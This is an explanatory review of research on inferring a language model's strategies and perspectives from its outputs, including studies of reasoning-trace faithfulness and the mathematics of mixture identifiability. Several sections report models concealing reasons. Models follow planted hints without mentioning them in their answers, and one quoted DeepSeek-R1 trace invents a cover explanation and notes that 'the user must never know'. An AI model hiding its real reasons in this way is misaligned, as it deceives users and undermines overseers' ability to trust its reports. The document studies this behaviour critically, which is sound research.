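# Can a language model's internal perspectives be identified from its outputs?

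## What is meant by a model's internal perspectives?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to answer questions, as with the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can often reach the same answer by more than one route. Many current models also write out pages of working before they answer, and this working can read like a discussion among several people, with proposals, objections and checks of earlier steps. People call what they find there perspectives, voices, strategies or personas, and often use the words interchangeably. But the words refer to different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

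A small example helps to keep them apart. Ask a model whether 391 is a prime number. One way to find out is to divide by small primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 all leave remainders, and 17 goes in exactly 23 times. (Nobody has to look beyond 19, because 20 × 20 is already more than 391.) The other way starts from the fact that 391 is 400 − 9, a difference of two squares, so it factors at once:

391 = 20² − 3² = (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 17 × 23

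Both routes end in "no".

### How a model produces a response

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network processes everything so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever it has already generated, and gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the arithmetic. The network turns the text into lists of numbers, one list for each token position. The list at the last position, a vector *h*, is the one that matters for the next token. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has a fixed vector *w*ᵢ of its own, and its score is the product *w*ᵢ · *h*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

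p(token *i*) = exp(*w*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it selects a stop token. The numbers the network computes during each run, including *h*, are its *activations*. They change with the text, while the vectors *w*ᵢ are part of the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

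Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any token, and a small early difference may grow. If one response to the 391 question opens with "Let me check 2" and another with "391 is close to 400", the rest of each will probably follow from its opening. So it is better to think of a model as having many possible responses to each prompt rather than one. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) formally describes a language model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over finite strings. That distribution is the *response distribution*, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

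The response distribution is too large to write out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens. In practice, people learn about the distribution by sampling it, asking the same question many times and examining the responses. Not all the variation in those responses comes from the random draw. Hydari and Iqbal note that changes of model version, the way a provider batches requests, and small numerical differences between runs can each shift the probabilities before any token is drawn.

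### Traces and final answers

A *reasoning model* produces its response in two parts. It first generates a *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A special token closes the trace, and the model then generates the *final answer*, the part meant for the user. As *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the process, the model samples the final answer given both the question and the trace. If *q* is the question, *r* a trace and *a* a final answer, then

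p(*a* | *q*) = Σᵣ p(*r* | *q*) · p(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The probability of a final answer is a sum over all the traces that could precede it. Traces that divide by 17, traces that subtract 9 from 400, and traces that contain nonsense all add to the probability of "no". A trace might contain the false claim that 391 is divisible by 3 and still end with the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore treats whether the final answer is correct and whether the trace validly derives it as separate questions.

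Many evaluations use only a model's final answers. An *answer profile* is any description of a model's behaviour based on those answers alone, such as an accuracy score or the rate at which two models agree. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on questions about prime numbers. They measured "mismatch", the share of questions on which the two versions gave different answers. Mismatch was zero if all the answers agreed, even if the steps differed. They also found that the June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, usually without showing any working. A model that calls every number composite gets 391 right, as does a model that finds its factors, 17 and 23.

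### Four senses of the word

**A voice within one trace.** Suppose a model factoring 391 tries 7, writes that this does not work, continues with "wait, 391 is 400 minus 9", and then doubts its result and multiplies 17 by 23 to check. Its trace may read like two or three people talking. In this sense, a perspective is a stretch of reasoning within a single text that reads as one viewpoint among several. To find such stretches on a large scale, researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores another model's writing. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models work by simulating a kind of group discussion. The researchers had a judge estimate how many perspectives a trace contains and assign every token to one of them. For one chemistry trace, the judge returned five perspectives, including a sceptical checker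 and a specialist in analogies, and these labels describe how the text reads to the judge.

An internal perspective can be a strategy that appears in some of a model's samples and not in others. A *strategy* is a procedure for reaching an answer that would also work on other problems. For example, any odd composite number can be factored by trial division or by searching for a way to write it as a difference of squares. A single response may not reveal this variety, since each sample may use one method without mentioning the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models' solutions to mathematics problems with human solutions, and found that repeated runs on 20 of the problems produced further strategies, though fewer with each round.

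Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe the response distribution as a *mixture*, the distribution that results from picking one of several sources at random and then drawing from it. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *z* for the strategy, and a short list of possible strategies,

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *z* of r(*z* | *x*) · g(*y* | *x*, *z*)

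Here r gives the probability of each strategy on this prompt, and g gives the probability of each response given the strategy. If 70% of responses to the 391 question used trial division and 30% used the difference of squares, r would be 0.7 for trial division and 0.3 for the difference of squares. The strategy *z* is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that affects what people observe. A response may make its strategy easy to guess, but it isn't labeled with *z*, and the network has no separate place where it stores *z*.

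How finely to distinguish strategies is partly a choice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint (such as coordinates versus classical geometry), but not if they differ only in wording, notation or layout. Two annotators using this definition agreed on 80% of 80 pairs of solutions, and an LLM judge matched the final human labels on 85%. Altabaa and Lafferty make finer distinctions, and in some tasks they treat a different order of steps as a different strategy. They might count testing divisors of 391 from 19 downwards as a new strategy, while Lee and colleagues' annotators would probably call it ordinary trial division.

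**A persona the model can express.** A *persona* is a stable character with recognisable traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the word for the characters that a model learns to simulate from its training text, including the helpful assistant. A model told to answer as a patient schoolteacher may explain what a prime is before it gets to 391, while a model told to answer as an irritable professor may write one line. Because a persona is stable, it should show in answers to many questions, so a single remark about 391 is weak evidence of one.

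**A pattern in the activations.** The last sense concerns the computation and not the text. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for patterns that correspond to eight roles in problem solving, such as "explorer", "solver" and "verifier". For each role they had a model respond under an instruction that encouraged the role and under another that discouraged it, averaged the activations in each condition, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction *v* in the space of activations. At every token of a trace they could then measure how far the current activations *a* point that way:

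score = (*v* · *a*) / |*v*|

On the 391 question, one might expect the "verifier" score to rise while the model multiplies 17 by 23 to check. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of eight changing scores a "polylogue", but say the term does not imply separate agents or voices inside the model. Other researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the activations. The label can be a role, a strategy or nearly anything else, so "a pattern in the activations" always means a pattern that a particular tool detects.

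### Why none of them implies another

The number of voices in a model's reasoning can easily differ from the number of strategies. A judge might well identify two voices in a trace that factors 391 through an argument between someone who divides and someone who distrusts the division, even if the only strategy used is trial division. Conversely, a hundred short traces, each written in a single voice, might include two strategies, with 70 traces using trial division and 30 factoring a difference of squares.

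Personas are also a poor guide to a model's internal perspectives. The schoolteacher and the professor can both divide by 17, and the plain assistant can divide in one sample and subtract squares in the next. A sceptical "wait" in the middle of a trace does not show that the model has a sceptical persona, since the same doubt may never appear on another question. A model that can write as hundreds of different characters may also show no sign of them when the question is about 391.

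A model's text and activations may not agree, even when the working is laid out in full. A 2023 argument over GPT-4 concerned whether written working shows that a model carried out the steps. Chen and colleagues had printed a response in which the model listed 33 primes to test as divisors of 19,997, stated that none divides it, and correctly concluded that it is prime. They considered the logic of such responses mostly sound. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model had only listed the divisors without checking them. They granted that the line between carrying out the procedure and pretending to is unclear, but held that a printed remainder for every division would be clear evidence of reasoning.

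Later experiments suggest that even that standard is too generous. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three models solve two-digit multiplications by writing out the partial products and then the total. For 17 × 23, the partial products could be 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which add up to 391. To test whether the total depended on these figures, the researchers altered a partial product and let the model continue. If 51 is changed to 55, a model that adds the written figures should give 395. A model that still gives 391 got the number another way, which Hong and colleagues take to be direct recall. They trained a probe on the outcomes of these tests and applied it to new problems.

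In 23.6% of responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the partial products added up correctly while the probe indicated recall, compared with 15.8% for Gemma2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B more often showed the opposite mismatch. In 26.2% of its responses, the probe indicated that the total depended on the partial products, but the written sum was incorrect. The study's probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out cases across its tasks, so some of these mismatches will be measurement errors, though it would be surprising if all of them were.

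A model's explanation of its own method can fail in the same way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that one Claude model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the 1. An internal pattern can also be present when nothing in the text matches it. Herrmann and colleagues found that the "explorer" direction stayed active in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training that hardly ever explored alternatives in its text. The direction could reflect activity that the model does not put into words, or it could be not specific to exploration, and Herrmann and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

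The four senses can still be related. Altabaa and Lafferty trained probes on a model that had learned several known procedures for tasks such as sorting and addition, and could often use them to identify from the activations which procedure the model was using in a response. But they had the correct labels because they had built the tasks. Someone who puts the 391 question to a commercial model has no such labels, and usually no access to the activations. They can collect only final answers, repeated samples and, where the provider shows them, reasoning traces. Which of the four kinds of perspective can be inferred from each of these outputs?

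## What does a profile of final answers leave out?

An accuracy score doesn't record how a model got the 391 question right, or anything else in the trace, such as a failed attempt with 7 or a multiplication at the end to check the result. How much this matters depends on what is left out. In 2026, several researchers tried to find that out by comparing final answers with the reasoning behind them.

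### Steps that disappear

Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, sorted the steps of mathematical solutions by the kind of thinking they involve. Bloom's taxonomy, which comes from education research, has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Restating a number from the problem counts as remembering, multiplying as applying, and checking a result as evaluating. Seven open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download and run, so anyone can read their traces) solved 3,138 problems, from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. An LLM judge divided the text into steps and assigned each one a level.

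Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but only 5.4% of those in the final answers. Analysing made up 12.7% of the trace steps and largely disappeared from the final answers. Remembering (27.8%) and applying (44.9%) made up nearly three quarters of the final answers. Similarly, a final answer to the 391 question might well state only that 391 = 17 × 23, leaving out the attempt with 7 and the check.

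The labels seem reliable. Two people labelled 1,633 steps under the same instructions, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly better than they agreed with each other, although they did not rate how the judge had divided the text into steps. However, the percentages are shares, and a tidy solution restates the given numbers, which raises the share of remembering and lowers the others. So the fall in the share of checks from 18.8% to 5.4% does not mean that the number of checks fell by the same proportion.

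An accuracy score also doesn't show how much the models' working differs. Evaluating made up 25.6% of the steps in one Qwen3 model's traces and 9.3% in those of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A model's working is weakly related to whether its answer is right. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Using only response length, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 61% of the time. Adding the Bloom levels and their order raised this to 68%, and the best sign of a correct solution was a step of applying followed by a step of evaluating.

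### The objection from brevity

These omissions need not be a problem, because a final answer is meant to be short. Mathematicians leave failed attempts out of published proofs, and readers don't regard that as concealment. The models in the Bloom study were instructed to solve each problem step by step, not to record every doubt, and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues describe the compression as expected. If a final answer contains no check, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not check and no evidence that it concealed anything.

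The objection is weaker when the answer leaves out the reason behind it. If a doctor recommends a drug because a sales representative praised it, a short recommendation that omits this is still misleading. A model's omission could also come from brevity, but that explanation is less likely if the model gives some kinds of reasons and omits others, or if it omits the reason even when asked for it.

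In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested reasons of this kind. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed the wrong option to a Stanford professor, another to unauthorised access to the answer key, and another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. Young then searched these responses for words related to the hint, such as "professor", "grader" or "unauthorized", and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and about 28.6% of the final answers.

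The figures varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, they were 93.0% of traces and 0.0% of final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they were 99.3% of traces and 79.9% of final answers.

The evidence doesn't establish Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence of the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. All these figures come from keyword matching, which he describes as approximate. The median trace ran from 827 tokens in one model to 3,818 in another, so a trace has far more chances than a short answer to contain one of the keywords. A trace can also contain a keyword without relying on the hint. When Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint, the rate was 69.7%. The prompt also told the models to "select exactly one answer". A model that replied with only a letter would score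 0.0% however willing it was to acknowledge the hint, which may fully explain the figure for GPT-OSS-120B.

In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, counted the combinations case by case, in a slightly different set of 10,506 responses that had followed a hint:

| Hint words appear in | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| trace and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
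| final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

These counts show how little a silent answer tells its reader. Across all the responses, 87.8% of traces contained a hint word. Among responses whose final answer contained none, the share was

5,820 / (5,820 + 1,236) ≈ 82.5%

A final answer with no sign of the professor is little evidence either way about whether the professor came up in the reasoning. When the final answer does contain a hint word, the reasoning also contains one 98.6% of the time.

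The share of responses with a hint word only in the trace varied with the kind of hint, which is some evidence that brevity isn't the only reason final answers leave hints out. When models followed the professor's hint, 58.8% of responses had a hint word in both the trace and the answer, and 38.7% had one only in the trace. The trace-only share rose to 62.7% for the unauthorised answer key and 72.2% for the supposed earlier answer. Mentioning a professor takes about as many words as mentioning an answer key, so brevity alone would not produce this difference. But the comparison is rough, because each hint had its own list of keywords and some hints swayed certain models more than others. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than intentional deception. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, it may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of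 the answer while still using it in the trace. This explanation is reasonable, but neither paper tests it.

A final answer can also contradict its trace, which brevity cannot explain because a wrong letter is no shorter than a right one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' answers up to eight times in a row without offering any new evidence. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C on a question about tonsils. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again in its trace and concluded C, but gave D as its final answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% and 50.0% of cases. An LLM judge extracted the conclusions from the traces, and a second judge agreed on 86% of a sample of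 these mismatches. A count of changed answers would not distinguish these cases from those in which the trace's conclusion changed too.

### Asking for the reason

The most direct test is to ask the model for its reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the model nearly always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers inserted a first-person passage into the model's reasoning trace, resolving to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue. The passage gave hatred of humans as the reason in the "extreme" version, and the co-opting of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups in the "plausible" version. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein,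 and an LLM judge decided whether the reply disclosed the planted reason.

Without the planted text, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With it, the results were as follows:

| Model | Item still listed (extreme) | Item still listed (plausible) | Reason disclosed (extreme) | Reason disclosed (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
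| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the answers, but the models mostly did not disclose this. They often gave a different reason, for instance that Einstein had done most of his work too early in the century. The models were asked for their reason and had room to give it, so brevity does not explain the omission. Brevity also does not explain why Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason about four times as often as the extreme one in response to the same question.

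The exact rates warrant caution. Hao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, because they counted a reply as disclosure only if it both restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also report 30,000 follow-up replies, as many as there were responses with planted text. If every such response got a follow-up question, some models had to explain the absence of an item that was on their list, and they could hardly give the planted reason. This would affect DeepSeek-R1 most.

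A more serious problem is the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) in the conversations Hao and colleagues print. It tells the model that its thinking section is private and that the user cannot see it without permission, which comes close to inviting the model to withhold its thinking. A model without this instruction might disclose more.

Still, one of these conversations is hard to describe as anything but concealment. When the user asked about Einstein, DeepSeek-R1's trace recalled the planted motive, stated that the model could not reveal it, and worked out a respectable explanation to give instead. The trace ended with the thought that "the user must never know". In another conversation the trace contained no such admission and treated the omission as a deliberately provocative choice, so even a reader with both texts might not have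 called it deception. Both cases began with a motive that the researchers had written. They show that a final answer can hide a reason, but not how often models hide reasons that they came up with themselves. (How far a model's own trace drives its answer is a separate question.)

### The same conclusion from different steps

Sometimes the model's reasoning is visible and the evaluator discards it. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, put the same questions to six models in seven languages. The models wrote numbered steps and then a final answer, all visible to the user. The researchers kept only pairs of responses in different languages that both reached the correct answer. Every pair would count as a perfect match under an accuracy score or an agreement rate.

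To compare the steps, they used a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, even across languages. They scaled its results so that 0 is the typical level for unrelated sentences and 1 is about the level for a sentence and its translation. For every step in one response they found the best match in the other, and averaged these best matches. Doing this in both directions gives two averages, *p* and *r*, and the similarity of the pair is

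S = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

S is high only if each response covers most of what is in the other. Across 18 combinations of model and test, its average ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. In one example, the English and Spanish responses both concluded that it is not safe to wear sandals in snow, but their S was 0.34. Only the English response considered whether thick socks would help, and only the Spanish one compared sandals with winter boots.

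A simpler method compares the two responses as wholes, and by that measure the sandals pair looked very similar (0.88 out of a maximum of 1). Sun and colleagues found that the two methods often give different results. Among the quarter of pairs that were most alike as wholes, between 52% and 67% fell outside the top quarter by S. The figure would be about 75% if the measures were unrelated, so they are loosely related. People who read both languages also rated whether the reasoning in each pair was the same. Their ratings had a correlation with S of 0.37 for 60 English–Chinese pairs and 0.44 for 60 English–Spanish pairs, and almost no correlation with the whole-response measure.

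Changing the language explains only part of the difference between responses. As a control, the researchers reworded English questions in English and compared the responses to the two versions. For 272 of 337 questions, these were more alike than responses in different languages, so language does matter. But the two English responses also differed from each other. The researchers did not randomly sample several responses to an identical prompt, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference would appear without any change to the prompt.

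Responses with different steps can also share a strategy. In a problem about compressing a gas, the Hindi and Russian responses both worked out the original volume, applied Boyle's law and converted the units. Their S was only 0.27, lower than for the sandals, because one response put several operations into a single step and the other spread them out. If a strategy is defined as a reusable procedure, both responses used the same one. So the study shows that matching answers can come with different supporting steps, but not that a model thinks differently in Hindi and Russian.

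The discarded steps can still help find errors. In 225 of about 11,400 pairs of responses with matching answers, both languages led to the same wrong answer, which comparing the answers cannot reveal. The least similar quarter of pairs by S contained 44% of these shared errors, compared with the 25% expected in a random quarter. Most of this excess probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since responses to hard questions also tend to differ more. Someone with limited time to check answers could still use S to choose which to check first.

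### One score for two kinds of response

Final answers are often not short even when someone asks for short ones, and an average can then combine two quite different ways of answering. The objection from brevity relies on the assumption that the answers are short when requested.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it reasons step by step. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) checked what the direct answers contained. They told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On a test of competition mathematics, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens. Of these long replies, 68% contained a step of reasoning that was not in the question, compared with almost none of the short ones. One model, asked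 to divide 10 by a fraction, wrote an 84-token reply that began by explaining that you multiply by the reciprocal. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the share of long replies varied from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

If *w* is the share of long replies, the accuracy score for direct answers is

accuracy = *w* · (accuracy of long replies) + (1 − *w*) · (accuracy of short replies)

On the competition problems, long replies were correct 38.0% of the time and short ones 24.3%. With *w* at 0.43, overall accuracy is about 30%, which is not the accuracy of either kind. Ariel and colleagues also "forced" answers by writing the beginning of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. On the questions that had drawn long replies, these answers were correct only 17.7% of the time, so the long replies' higher accuracy was not due to easier questions.

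The effect on conclusions can be large. The strongest model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for direct answers, it gave long replies to 79% of the competition problems, so it was already reasoning in most of the answers that were supposed to have none. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The 2.7-point gain alone would wrongly suggest that this model gets little from written reasoning.

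The same problem affected comparisons between models. In about one pair of models in five, switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more from reasoning. On the competition problems, the common claim that larger models gain more held in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in four of eight with forced answers.

In this case, the replies contained the information missing from the accuracy score. An evaluator who kept them could count the long ones without knowing the correct answers. The accuracy score alone is not enough to recover *w*, because many combinations of shares and accuracies produce the same total.

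### What final answers are good for

People who use a model mostly see its final answers, so a profile of those answers measures what users receive. The accuracy score is the right measure of how often a model gives its users correct answers, whatever happened in the trace. Similarly, Young's 28.6% is a fair estimate of how often someone who reads only the final answer would see any mention of the hint, though it is far too low as a measure of what the models took into account.

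Forced answers are better for studying what reasoning adds, but requested answers can be a better baseline for deciding which models to prompt step by step. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use step-by-step prompting for only a third of its models and asks the others for just the final answer. On the competition problems, choosing that third by the gains over forced answers gave 13 fewer points of improvement per chosen model than choosing by the gains over requested answers. Requested answers are what the team's users would otherwise get, including any reasoning the models do without being asked.

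Final answers can also reveal an unstated influence if someone changes the input and compares the results. Young knew that the hints had worked because the same models had given different answers without them, and Hao and colleagues knew that their planted text had worked because Einstein disappeared from the lists. Without the answers to the plain questions, Young could not have told which wrong answers came from the hints and which were ordinary mistakes.

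## Why can different mixtures of strategies give the same answers?

Ariel and colleagues could count the long and short replies behind an accuracy score because they could read the replies. We can't count strategies this way when a model answers the 391 question with just "no". We can only measure how often it gives each answer, and many different mixtures of strategies produce the same frequencies. More answers of the right kind can sometimes identify the true mixture, but in other cases no number of answers would.

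### What it means to identify a mixture

The mixture formula from Altabaa and Lafferty, with *z* for the strategy, is

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *z* of r(*z* | *x*) · g(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Repeated sampling estimates the left side, but the shares r and the response probabilities g on the right side are both unknown. Suppose a model uses trial division on 70% of runs and gets 391 right on 90% of those. It uses the difference of squares on the other 30% and gets 391 right on 40% of those. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Now suppose a second model uses each method on half of its runs, and is right every time with one method and half the time with the other. Its accuracy is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

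Two solutions exist for every model. One gives all the strategies the same response probabilities, g(*y* | *x*, *z*) = p(*y* | *x*), so that *z* makes no difference. Altabaa and Lafferty point out that this fits the response distribution perfectly. The other treats every possible response as its own strategy, which also fits perfectly and is equally useless. An algorithm that learns strategies from responses therefore needs a criterion besides fit to choose between solutions.

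Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the distribution of the data fixes its unknown numbers uniquely. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, write the condition as follows, with θ for the whole set of unknown numbers (here, all the shares and response probabilities):

if p(*y*; θ) = p(*y*; θ′) for every *y*, then θ = θ′

The condition assumes that the distribution is already known exactly. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) stresses that identifiability is about what one could recover in principle, leaving aside sample size. If two mixtures give the same distribution, another million answers of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that distribution but would not show which mixture produced it.

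No mixture of two or more strategies meets the condition if it is taken literally. Someone can call trial division strategy 1 and the difference of squares strategy 2, or the reverse, and the formula gives the same result. *K* strategies can be numbered in *K*! ways, so five strategies have 120 numberings. This *label swapping* is harmless because it changes only the names, so a mixture counts as identifiable if the answers determine its parts apart from their order. Even then, someone may learn only that one strategy answers "yes" 70% of the time, and still have to work out what that strategy is.

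Having more possible answers than "yes" and "no" doesn't solve the problem by itself. Nguyen and colleagues study training data that people have labelled wrongly, where the true label is the unobserved *z*. In their example, three labels appear 25%, 45% and 30% of the time. The true shares could be about 18%, 59% and 23%, or about 13%, 70% and 17%. Each set, combined with its own error rates, gives exactly the observed percentages.

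### One answer per pick

Suppose model A says yes with probability 0.6 on every run. Model B picks a strategy at random at the start of each run, choosing "always yes" with probability 0.6 and "always no" with probability 0.4. A thousand runs of either model on the same question will contain about 600 yeses. Because B picks again on each run, any given sequence of answers has the same probability under both models, so the order doesn't help tell them apart. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) treats this as the ordinary kind of mixture, in which each pick yields one sample and the data has no groups.

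The models come apart if someone can get two answers under the same pick:

| Two answers under one pick | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| both yes | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| one of each | 0.48 | 0 |
| both no | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A single pair with one yes and one no rules out B. If no such pair turns up, the share of pairs with two yeses soon distinguishes the models, because it is 0.36 under A and 0.60 under B. Subtracting the square of the yes-rate, 0.36, from that share gives the variance of the yes-rate from pick to pick. This is 0 for A, where every pick has the same yes-rate, and 0.24 for B.

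Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use the same idea to measure gaps in a model's knowledge. A program that predicts heads with probability 50% may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Two tosses of the same coin can help distinguish these cases, while a single toss can't, because a biased coin lands the same way twice more often than a fair one. Johnson and colleagues therefore train models on pairs of answers to each question.

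Whether two answers share a pick depends on when the model picks. Suppose a third model always says yes to 60% of a set of questions and always says no to the rest. Two fresh runs of the same question share a pick, because the question determines the answer, so repeated sampling will quickly distinguish this model from A. But if a model picks afresh on each run, as when it opens one response with "Let me check 2" and the next with "391 is close to 400", repeated final answers to one question can't reveal the mixture. They can show that a model treats different questions differently, but not that it treats the same question in different ways that happen to give the same answers.

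### When two answers are too few

Even two answers under the same pick may not be enough. Take a model with two strategies that it uses equally often, one that says yes 30% of the time and one that says yes 70% of the time. Compare it with a model that uses a 10% strategy on a fifth of its picks and a 60% strategy on the other four fifths. Both say yes half the time:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5

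0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5

They also give two yeses equally often:

0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29

0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.29

It follows that they give two noes equally often too (0.29), and one of each equally often (0.42). Pairs of answers can't distinguish these models, though one uses its low strategy on half its picks and the other on only a fifth. A third answer does distinguish them:

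| Yeses out of three | Rates 0.3 and 0.7 | Rates 0.1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.351 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.279 |
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.197 |

These two models belong to an infinite family. If *s* is the share of the strategy with the lower yes-rate, every mixture with the following rates gives the same results for pairs:

lower rate = 0.5 − 0.2 · √((1 − *s*) / *s*)

higher rate = 0.5 + 0.2 · √(*s* / (1 − *s*))

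Both rates stay between 0 and 1 as long as *s* is between about 0.14 and 0.86. So even unlimited pairs of answers couldn't show whether the model uses the lower strategy on a seventh of its picks or on six sevenths. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) demonstrates this problem using simulated data from two components. With two trials per pick, the estimate spreads over the whole family of matching mixtures.

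With three answers, anyone who knows that there are exactly two strategies can solve for them. Let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the probabilities that one, two and three answers under the same pick are all yes, and let *a* and *b* be the two yes-rates. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use a pair of equations that amount to

*m*₂ = (*a* + *b*) · *m*₁ − *ab*

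*m*₃ = (*a* + *b*) · *m*₂ − *ab* · *m*₁

With 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185, these equations give *a* + *b* = 1 and *ab* = 0.21, so the rates are 0.3 and 0.7. Replacing 0.185 with 0.173 gives *a* + *b* = 0.7 and *ab* = 0.06, so the rates are 0.1 and 0.6. In each case, the overall yes-rate of 0.5 then determines the shares.

A mixture can be identifiable but still very hard to estimate, because the solution is very sensitive to error. A change of 0.012 in *m*₃ moves the share of the lower strategy from 50% to 20%. The clearest difference in the table is in the proportion of groups with exactly two yeses (0.315 against 0.351), and reducing the standard error of that figure to half the gap takes about 700 groups of three.

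### How many answers are enough

Zhang and Martinez prove that *N* yes-or-no answers under the same pick determine only the probabilities *m*₁ to *m*_N. A mixture of *K* strategies has *K* yes-rates and *K* − 1 free shares, since the last share is whatever remains. Identifying these 2*K* − 1 unknowns therefore requires *N* to be at least 2*K* − 1.

This many answers is also enough, though counting alone doesn't prove it. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) credits Teicher (1963) with proving that 2*K* − 1 answers per pick are both necessary and sufficient when each component is binomial, meaning that the answers under a strategy are independent draws with the same yes-rate. Two strategies need three answers per pick, three strategies need five, and ten need nineteen. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) traces how later work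 extended the result to answers with more than two options.

It also holds for responses of any kind, including whole texts. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) assumes only that the responses in a group are independent draws from the same component, whatever that component's distribution. It proves that 2*K* − 1 responses per group always identify a mixture of *K* components, and that for any *K*, some different mixtures agree on groups of 2*K* − 2. The two models with equal pairs are an example with *K* = 2.

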